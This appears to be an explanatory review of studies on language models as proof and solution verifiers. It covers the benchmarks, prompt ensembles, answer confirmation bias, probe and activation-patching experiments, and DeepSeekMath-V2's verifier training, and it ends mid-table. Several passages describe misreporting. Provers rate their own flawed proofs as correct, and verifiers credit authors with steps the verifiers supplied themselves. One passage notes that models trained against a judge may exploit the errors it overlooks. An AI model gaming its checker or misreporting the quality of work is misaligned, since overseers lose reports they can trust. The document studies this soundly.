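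Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to too high a standard. The model treated routine omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as real errors.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Kong and colleagues' second score also depends on the verifier's reasons. They had gpt-oss-120b compare each verifier's explanation with the expert's. It agreed with human assessors on this task 96.7% of the time. A correct rejection gets full credit if it identifies all the relevant errors, and three-quarters if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false complaints. It gets half credit if it misses the fatal error, and a wrong verdict gets none.

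On this scale, GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 37.9 to 35.0. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 per correct rejection (55.1/73.3) and Claude about 0.92. Claude rejected few flawed proofs, but its reasons were usually good. GPT-5.5's average could mean that it found the fatal error every time but missed some minor ones, or that it gave a perfect analysis half the time and missed the fatal error the other half.

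Asking a model to identify the first faulty step in a proof measures its checking more clearly than asking only whether the proof is valid. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports that, in tests from August 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 88.3% of a set of olympiad-style proofs but got both the verdict and the first faulty step right on only 72.3%. On university textbook proofs, the figures were 87.0% and 75.0%. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, so their errors were probably easier to find than those in proofs by current models.

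### Why a good prover can be a poor judge

Judging a proof takes different skills from writing one. A model writing a proof can choose an approach that avoids any step it can't justify, but a model checking someone else's proof has to follow the given argument and notice what is missing. A model that is good at writing proofs may even overlook a gap because it fills in the missing step so easily.

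Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs to judge. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, across 11 entries (ten models, one of them at two settings). Better provers were also better at rejecting flawed proofs (0.78). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), so proving ability had little relation to balanced F1 (0.21). With only 11 entries, chance could easily explain every correlation except the first.

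The errors GPT-5.5 makes when writing proofs also differ from those it misses when checking them. When it failed to prove something, it had most often gone wrong from the start, for example by trying to disprove a true statement. Of its 94 failed proofs, 13 made an unjustified leap and only one was mainly an incomplete argument. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a verifier, 51 contained an unjustified leap and 14 an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing proofs may still miss it when judging them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the errors a verifier misses depend on which errors the proofs contain. Intern-S2, a much more lenient verifier, also missed a similar mix.

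Models seem to need some skill at solving problems to check proofs well. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues gave 23 general-purpose models solutions to olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them to label every step as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Further down the ranking, models accepted more of the correct steps but caught fewer of the incorrect ones, and the weakest approved almost every step. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, but that ability isn't enough. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best provers but accepted 62% of flawed proofs.

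As a verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both models caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini probably missed its own errors because they were harder to find, not because it was lenient with its own work.

### The same proof, a different verdict

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much a model's verdict depends on the prompt and on chance. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded these proofs, and where they used a scale from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as valid.

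Balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates), averaged over three datasets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores on VerifierBench are much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.5%. The VerifierBench proofs cover more advanced mathematics, and Kong and colleagues selected them for difficulty. A verifier's accuracy on one set of proofs is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

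The three prompts differed mainly in strictness. One gave the model little guidance, one had it grade the proof on a seven-point scale, and one had it check every step strictly. With the step-by-step prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many valid ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading one step at a time may miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent gap.

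The same small change in the task can also help one model and hurt another. Pandit and colleagues first asked verifiers to name the first faulty step, then asked them to label every step and used the labels to find the first faulty one. The change raised balanced F1 from 52.5% to 62.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 45.2% to 33.6% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

A model may give different verdicts on the same proof even when the prompt is identical. Naik and colleagues had each model judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B was consistent on only 76.8% of the proofs, so nearly one proof in four could pass or fail by chance. The larger commercial models were more consistent, and every model improved when it had more time to reason.

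Human graders also disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators then graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large differences count for more than small ones. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks that well. The paper cites earlier work reporting about 90% human agreement on right-or-wrong verdicts in competitions. Some of a verifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases where experts would also disagree.

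### How a verifier passes a flawed proof

Most of the gap between the small and large models came from accepting flawed proofs. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones. The two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected valid proofs. Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a "false negative" because they treat an error as the thing to detect.

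Naik and colleagues read the explanations that GPT-OSS-120B gave for accepting flawed proofs. In some cases the model repeated the faulty argument. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the model wrote out the same combination and approved it. A simple error of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is not greater than 4 − 1.

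In other cases the verifier silently repaired the proof. One proof left out part of a case analysis, and the verifier invented the missing justification and accepted the proof as if the author had supplied it. Mathematicians also fill in gaps as they read, and journals expect them to when the gap is routine. The verifier's mistake was doing this for a step that the proof depended on.

Naik and colleagues found a prompt that uses this habit. "Proof Repair" instructs the model to act as an editor and identify what would have to change at each step if that step were wrong. The model must judge the proof incorrect if it needs any specific change, so a repair now counts as evidence against the proof. With this prompt, the model found the incomplete case analysis.

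*SnapJudge* (October 2026) also uses repair, here to measure how serious a flaw is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to list every defect in a proof, pick the worst, and try to write out the missing step. The severity score, from 0 to 10, depended on how the repair went. The test used 17 proofs in which conference reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The flawed proofs averaged 7.1 and the others 4.2. With one proof picked at random from each group, the flawed one would have the higher score 81% of the time. Scores within each group varied by more than two points on average, so no cutoff would separate the groups cleanly.

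### Combining different prompts

Proof Repair was one of 12 prompts for finding errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the prompts and revised them by testing GPT-OSS-120B on 140 flawed proofs until the model could find almost every error with at least one prompt. The model found 137 of the 140 errors using all the prompts, compared with 108 using only the strictest one. GPT-5 Mini had described the error in each proof using a reference solution and the grading guide, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions by hand.

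Even a fairly small model can find most of these errors if it gets enough different prompts. But with the same prompts it also rejected valid proofs, 37.3% of them in the worst case, so finding the errors doesn't show that it can judge proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would perform well on both valid and invalid proofs.

The final ensemble uses 12 calls to the model and doesn't include Proof Repair. Five calls repeat a general grading prompt. The other seven each use a different specialized prompt, for example to check that every theorem's conditions hold or that the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it, so it needs votes from both groups.

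On one dataset, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict three times rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, so the prompts weren't tailored to Qwen. Variety was important, because repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse, as did merging all the instructions into one long prompt.

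Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't require the largest models. But on the dataset they used for tuning, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs even with the ensemble, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 5% without it.

### Training a verifier on expert labels

Kong and colleagues instead trained a verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert-labeled proofs. They used reinforcement learning and tested each addition on 94 held-out proofs:

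| Verifier | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the right reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More labeled proofs, most of them flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accept only if all eight checks accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

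Much of the early improvement in TNR came with more rejections of valid proofs. The extra labeled proofs made this worse because most of them were flawed, so the verifier learned to reject too often. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. Strong models then checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed became examples of valid proofs. The TPR rose by almost 25 points, and the TNR fell by less than three.

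If 40% of proofs were valid, the final verifier's precision would be 78%, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5 on the same set. The margin is uncertain because, if about half of the 94 proofs are flawed, a five-point difference in true negative rate amounts to only two or three proofs. The verifier may also have benefited from training on many proofs of problems from the same benchmark. When it grades new proofs for the benchmark, it also sees a reference solution, which a verifier of original research wouldn't have.

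### Research proofs and the newest models

Research proofs are hard to judge partly because specialists leave many conventions unstated, a difficulty that exam problems mostly avoid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a June test on 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. Ordinary model judges missed the flawed statements in the invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over trivial or imaginary gaps. A stricter step-by-step system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. It objected to one of the other three because the proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allowed to be zero. Experts assume that these entries are nonzero in matrices of this kind.

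Valid proofs are rare on hard research problems, so a verifier should avoid rejecting them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how many flawed proofs a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. They used weaker models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability. When either model judged each solution to the First Proof problems once, it rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, and the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof.

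gpt-oss-120b did better with a narrower question. When it judged whole First Proof solutions, it rated a flawed one as more suspect than a valid one in 68% of pairs. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one in 90% of pairs. Nie and colleagues used this difference to design OSVerify, a program in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious.

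None of these benchmarks gives a TPR or TNR for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The evidence on models close to them consists of individual cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, November 2026) reports that OSVerify found mistakes OpenAI's internal review had missed in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. Under VerifierBench's rules, "invalid" would be the right verdict on all 11, although a mathematician would want to know that the errors could be fixed.

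Another case involves a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve separate checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that affected three places in the draft. Liu, who helped write both the proof and OSVerify, does not say how many times the program missed an error or raised a false alarm when reviewing research papers. If each of the 12 checks had had an independent 25% chance of finding the error, all 12 would have missed it only about 3% of the time. Either this error was very hard for these models to find, or the checks tended to miss it for the same reason.

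## Why do models accept bad reasoning that ends in the right answer?

A right final answer can lead a model to judge bad reasoning as sound, which Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) call answer confirmation bias in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They measured it in nine reasoning models and compared the models with 195 people. The models checked solutions written by others, so the experiment doesn't test how well they check their own.

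An earlier experiment found that a wrong result can override correct steps. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took correct chains of thought, changed one or more digits in the final result, and gave them back to models as their own earlier thinking. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reworked a long multiplication correctly as far as the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered total, which has 389 in place of 388. The test was small, with six word problems besides the arithmetic, and its models are now old.

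### Four ways to spoil a solution

Sun and colleagues started with problems that had correct solutions, taken mainly from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. From these they made 1,001 flawed versions that keep the right answer. Their grading instructions include a problem about a class of 24 students, in which half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework. The correct solution is 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4. The four types of flaw would look like this:

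- Missing premises: the question asks only how many students are doing homework, but the solution still uses the 24, the half and the third.
- Shuffled steps: "24 − 20 = 4" comes first, before the solution has worked out the 20.
- Missing step: the solution leaves out something it needs, such as 12 + 8 = 20.
- Circular argument: the solution asserts that the answer must be 4 because only 4 fits.

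A model that solves the problem itself and compares answers will find nothing wrong with the last three. It will also find nothing wrong with the first if it fills in the missing facts from the solution.

Two control sets contain 861 solutions each. One pairs sound reasoning with right answers and the other pairs flawed reasoning with wrong answers, so in both sets the answer is a good guide to the reasoning. Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. Sun and colleagues counted any mark below 3 on a flawed solution as a detection, whatever reason the grader gave.

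### The matchbox cars

In one problem, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. If t is the number of trucks, then t + 2t = 60, so t = 20.

The circular solution does not include this calculation. It relies on a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", by which the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20", and on the claim that with any other number of trucks, the collection would not be this particular collection.

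GPT-6 Astra gave the student's solution full marks. It credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation the student never wrote, and then solved the equation itself. It treated the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless terminology.

Astra's reading has some basis. One sentence of the solution describes 20 as the number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, which is roughly the equation in words. But the solution never derives 20 from that condition. The model supplied the derivation and credited it to the student, much as the verifiers in Naik and colleagues' study silently repaired flawed proofs.

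### How models and people scored

| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well on every task except the last, which was to catch flawed solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of them, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Most models caught the circular arguments, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. They did worse on competition problems than on school problems.

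Gemini 3 Flash had written all the wrong-answer solutions, so the models might have recognized its style instead of finding the errors. To test this, Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

The human participants were American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same marking scheme and examples as the models, and earned a small bonus for each correct response. The percentage of flaws they caught was 6.3 points lower than the percentage of problems they solved. The gap was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5, so people's ability to judge reasoning was closer to their ability to solve problems than the models' was.

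The best models still caught more of the flaws than people did, and they were less likely to mark down sound work. On the solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was about 79% for people, at least 87% for Fable 5, and between 71% and 74% for GPT-5.

The comparison also favors people, because they were given only GSM8K problems, while the models' scores include harder competition problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models, but the models would probably have scored higher on GSM8K alone.

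Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the models' failures. They wrote more when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving the problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

### Is a missing step always a flaw?

People marked down close to 50% of the solutions with missing steps, which Sun and colleagues describe as near chance. But they marked down only about 17% of the sound solutions, so they weren't simply guessing. They either missed the remaining omissions or didn't think they deserved a lower mark.

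One of the omissions concerns Henry's 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The flawed solution includes the correct distance left after the first stop, 40 miles, and the correct answer, 25, but leaves out the step of subtracting 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the 15 miles were never mentioned but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction without writing it down. Sun and colleagues count this as inventing an excuse, but some teachers would make the same assumption about such a short calculation.

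Under the marking scheme, logical leaps should lose marks, but none of its six worked examples has a missing step. The examples do include shuffled steps and missing premises, so the models' failures on shuffled steps are harder to excuse. GPT-5.4 recalculated every figure in one shuffled solution, called the order "not ideal" and awarded full marks, although the instructions included an example with the same fault and a mark of 1.

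Omissions are hard to spot in other subjects too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations. People reported an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those containing a contradiction and 16% of those with no planted error. Omissions were also the hardest errors for six models to spot. Park and colleagues suggest that people may assume a missing step was too obvious to state.

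Models catch far more omissions when the prompt tells them to look for them. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, models caught 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. Some of the failures to catch Sun and colleagues' missing steps may therefore reflect a different standard for what counts as a flaw. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem. It reports ten solutions that passed an automatic check despite missing an important step, most of which used a method that could plausibly have been completed into a correct proof.

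### What the models wrote while grading

Sun and colleagues offer three lines of evidence that a correct final answer itself influences a model's verdict on the solution. The first comes from the models' chains of thought, which Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted by how the model approached the task and how it handled the flaw. A model might solve the problem independently and compare results, or follow the student's steps. It might then miss the flaw, notice something odd and invent a justification for it, or penalize it.

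When the answer was right, the models often solved the problem themselves, and they often missed flaws or explained them away. They rarely invented justifications when the answer was wrong. Models can also go wrong while tracing the student's steps, as GPT-6 Astra did with the matchbox cars. In a sample of 100 chains that the researchers labeled by hand, 62 traced the student's steps.

This evidence is weak. Haiku agreed with the human labels on the approach in 73 of the 100 cases, but random labels in the same proportions would have agreed in about 51. The prompt also described the solution as deliberately flawed, so Haiku could only classify an acceptance as a missed flaw or an invented excuse. The labels describe how the models failed but don't show that the right answer caused the failures.

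For the closed models, Haiku worked from summaries of chains of thought, and the chains themselves may be inaccurate records of the models' reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains from their reasoning models.

### What the models' activations contain

As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something about the text. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the relevant information, though the model may not use it.

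Sun and colleagues trained probes on four open models to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probes used the activations at the end of the solution, just before the model began its evaluation. They trained the first set of probes on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. In gpt-oss-20b, the best probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, accuracy fell below 50%, so the probe also classified most of them as valid.

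In that training data, a solution was valid exactly when the model had accepted it, so the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity. It would then have failed whenever the verdict was wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on data that also included wrongly accepted solutions. In gpt-oss-20b, its accuracy on such solutions was still close to chance. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

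Their breakdown by type of flaw suggests a more complicated explanation. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that the model's verdict and the second kind of probe each caught.

| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b, verdict | gpt-oss-20b, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
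| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

gpt-oss-20b's verdict missed 77.2% of the shuffled solutions. The probe must have caught at least 79% of these (61.2 of the 77.2 percentage points), even if it also caught every solution that the verdict caught. This assumes that the verdict's and the probe's percentages describe comparable sets of solutions. The probe's overall accuracy on accepted solutions could still be near chance if it missed most of the other flaws.

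The activations therefore appear to contain a clear signal of shuffled steps that the verdict doesn't reflect. However, the probe could be detecting that the text is out of order even if the model doesn't represent the argument as invalid. For missing premises, the probe did little better than the verdict, so the model may not detect the flaw at all.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's activations at ten points during its evaluation. For flawed solutions that gpt-oss-20b went on to accept, the probes' estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict. As the model reasoned about these solutions, its activations became more like those for a sound solution.

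### Changing only the answer

To test whether the right answer makes a model accept a flawed solution, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. They recorded the model's activations at the altered answer. Then, using a method called activation patching, they ran the original solution again and replaced the activations at the right answer with the recorded ones. The text was the same as before, but the model processed the answer as if it were wrong.

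Replacing the activations in every layer changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52–86% of cases, depending on the model. Typing the wrong answer into the text had a similar effect. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed 14–47% of the verdicts. The results varied little between the four types of flaw, so a right answer seems to make models more likely to accept all of them.

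The experiment shows that the right answer helps cause the model to accept the solution. It doesn't show that the model would have detected the bad reasoning if the answer were wrong, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one example, gpt-oss-20b accepted a pompous, empty argument about an algebraic expression. After the patch, it rejected the argument because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but it still didn't object to the empty reasoning. In another example, it still accepted the solution after the patch and called the answer correct, although it was now processing a wrong one.

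A better test would leave the solution's answer unchanged and vary only what the verifier believes the right answer is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), using physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, so the mistakes occurred naturally. The researchers counted false statements as errors but not omitted steps, which avoids the dispute about omissions.

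In 82 of the solutions, the model had made a mistake and reached a wrong answer. Seven verifiers judged each of these under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the true answer, and with the solution's own wrong answer presented as known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the verifiers reported an error was 66 percentage points lower with the wrong reference answer than with the true one, and 39 points lower than with no reference.

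Verifiers given a false reference answer often passed solutions whose errors they had found without one. In 177 cases, a verifier with no reference answer correctly identified the first faulty step. The verifiers passed the solution in only two of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one. Even Claude Fable 5, a strong model, reported an error in 83% of the solutions with no reference answer but in only 19% with the false one.

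The effect also worked in reverse. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the verifiers a wrong reference answer for 50 sound solutions, the rate of reported errors rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly rejected cases, the verifier blamed an intermediate step.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable to give weight to an answer described as known to be correct. But the verifiers were asked to find errors in the reasoning, and these errors were still there. The experiment shows that a belief about the answer can lead a model to accept an error it is able to find. It doesn't show how often this happens when the belief comes from the model's own solution, as it may in Sun and colleagues' test.

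Answer confirmation bias can't explain all over-acceptance, since verifiers also pass many flawed proofs that have no final answer to confirm.

### How often a right answer hides bad reasoning

Sun and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so their results don't show how often models reach right answers by bad reasoning. The solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' study give some idea. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 contained a false step, but in most of these the model later repaired the error or the answer didn't depend on it. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of the two was for a question that asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player mutes the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its argument was about the amplitude instead.

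Eight verifiers caught an average of about 52% of the errors in those 24 solutions without seeing the correct answer, and about 44% when they were given it. With so few solutions, that difference could be due to chance. For solutions with wrong answers, giving verifiers the correct answer raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points. A benchmark that provides the correct answer may therefore make verifiers look better at checking reasoning than they are.

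Models can also miss bad reasoning that they wrote themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write flawed explanations and later judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58 when the explanation supported a right answer and 0.79 when it supported a wrong one. With right answers, scores ranged from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o. Most of the questions weren't mathematical, and a low score could also mean that the model had failed to write a flawed explanation.

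### Detecting an error without reporting it

Sun and colleagues' probe results raise the question of whether a model fails to detect an error or detects it but doesn't report it. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes perception from verbalization. Perception means that the model's internal signals differ between correct and incorrect solutions, and verbalization means that its yes-or-no verdict reflects that difference.

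The researchers began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and 51 hard AIME problems that it could not solve. They then measured the probability that various models assigned to a fixed final answer after correct working and after corrupted working. The difference was close to zero in every case, which the researchers interpreted as a general limit on models' ability to judge reasoning.

The companion paper, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, describes how a reviewer found the mistake. The corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer, so a model could assign that answer a high probability just by copying it, and the test could not detect whether the intermediate steps had any effect. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately kept the right answer in their flawed solutions to see whether it would mislead a model.

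The researchers ran four new tests on 11 open models. One changed the displayed answer along with the working, another asked for an explicit verdict, and another measured the probability the model assigned to each token. Two of the tests found a difference between correct and corrupted solutions for every model and every problem. The verdicts from all the Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models were informative, but those from the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 barely distinguished correct solutions from corrupted ones.

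The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 examples that taught it only to answer yes or no. After five minutes of training, its score for distinguishing the two kinds of solution rose from zero to 2.67. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so it probably learned to express a difference already present in its internal signals.

This result is consistent with the probe results from Sun and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A model can find an altered token improbable without representing the whole argument as invalid, and a solution with a missing step may not contain any improbable tokens. Sun and colleagues' results on shuffled steps fit the idea that a model can detect a flaw without reporting it, but their results on missing premises suggest that it sometimes fails to detect the flaw. The ICML study also used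 mostly base and instruction-tuned models, many without the reasoning training that interested Sun and colleagues.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly reports that probes detected corrupted intermediate steps that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. But a signal that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that activations after the first step predicted fairly well whether a chain of thought would fail, but describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

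Sometimes the model's output also differs between sound and flawed solutions, but the cutoff for accepting them is in the wrong place. Suppose a model gives sound solutions a 95% probability of being correct and flawed ones 70%. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepts both, but a cutoff of 80% would separate them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that misplaced cutoffs explained most of the apparent advantage of probes in its tests, and that fixing them required no access to the model's activations. Sun and colleagues don't report whether a stricter cutoff would catch the shuffled solutions.

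### Is training responsible?

Sun and colleagues suspect that answer confirmation bias comes from reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers. In their view, this teaches a model to produce answers and confirm them, but not to judge each step. They present this as an interpretation because they did not compare models before and after such training.

Other evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made the Qwen3 models better at checking solutions from other model families, the kind of checking Sun and colleagues tested. Newer reasoning models also did much better than o1 on the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest some developers may already have found ways to improve this ability.

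Rewarding final answers doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because models trained to judge individual steps have a similar problem. Sun and colleagues tested several of these models, known as process reward models, and they failed in much the same way. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught only 49% of the solutions that reached the right answer with a step missing.

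The researchers propose that final answers may influence these models indirectly. To avoid paying people to label every step, developers often have another model complete the solution many times from a given step, then score that step by how many completions reach the right answer. In the homework problem, a capable model could finish correctly even if the solution had left out 12 + 8 = 20, so the step after the gap would still get a high score. The process reward model would learn to accept the gap. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation either.

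## Can training make a model a better checker of its own work?

If rewarding models for right answers leaves them prone to accept bad reasoning, rewarding them for judging solutions accurately might correct this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this for written proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, using an open model of the same name from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other groups have tried it for final answers, mostly with small models. The training usually makes models better at judging solutions, but the gains are uneven. A model trained to score well with a judge may also learn which errors the judge overlooks.

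### Why rewarding answers leaves checking untrained

When training rewards only the final answer, a model that gets a problem wrong gets no reward, whether or not it detected the mistake. Checking can increase the reward if it leads to a correction. But if the model finds an error it can't correct, guessing has a higher expected reward than reporting that it failed, because the guess might be right.

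Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *LeanPRM* that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on final answers raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. The share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose only from 48.2% to 48.3%, and its scores on four other tests of checking fell slightly.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar weakness in models that write proofs. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

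### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to check proofs

The training involves a verifier, a second model that checks the verifier's objections (the "meta-verifier"), and a prover that writes proofs and assesses them.

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, its reward was:

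R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To address this, the researchers had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and used those grades to train the meta-verifier, which assesses whether the objections are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta. The average R_meta rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' proof scores as accurately as before. The 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the same meta-verifier.

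The prover starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof, then an assessment of that proof with its own score, s′. The verifier supplies the score s that counts, and the prover's reward is:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_self), where R_self = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier gives it 0. If the prover gives its proof a perfect score of 1, s′ and s differ by 1, so R_self is 0 and the total reward is 0. If it describes the flaw accurately and gives the proof 0, the reward is 0.24. The table shows the reward for each score the verifier might give, assuming the meta-verifier gives the honest assessment full marks.

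| Verifier's score | Prover claims a perfect proof | Prover assesses the proof accurately |
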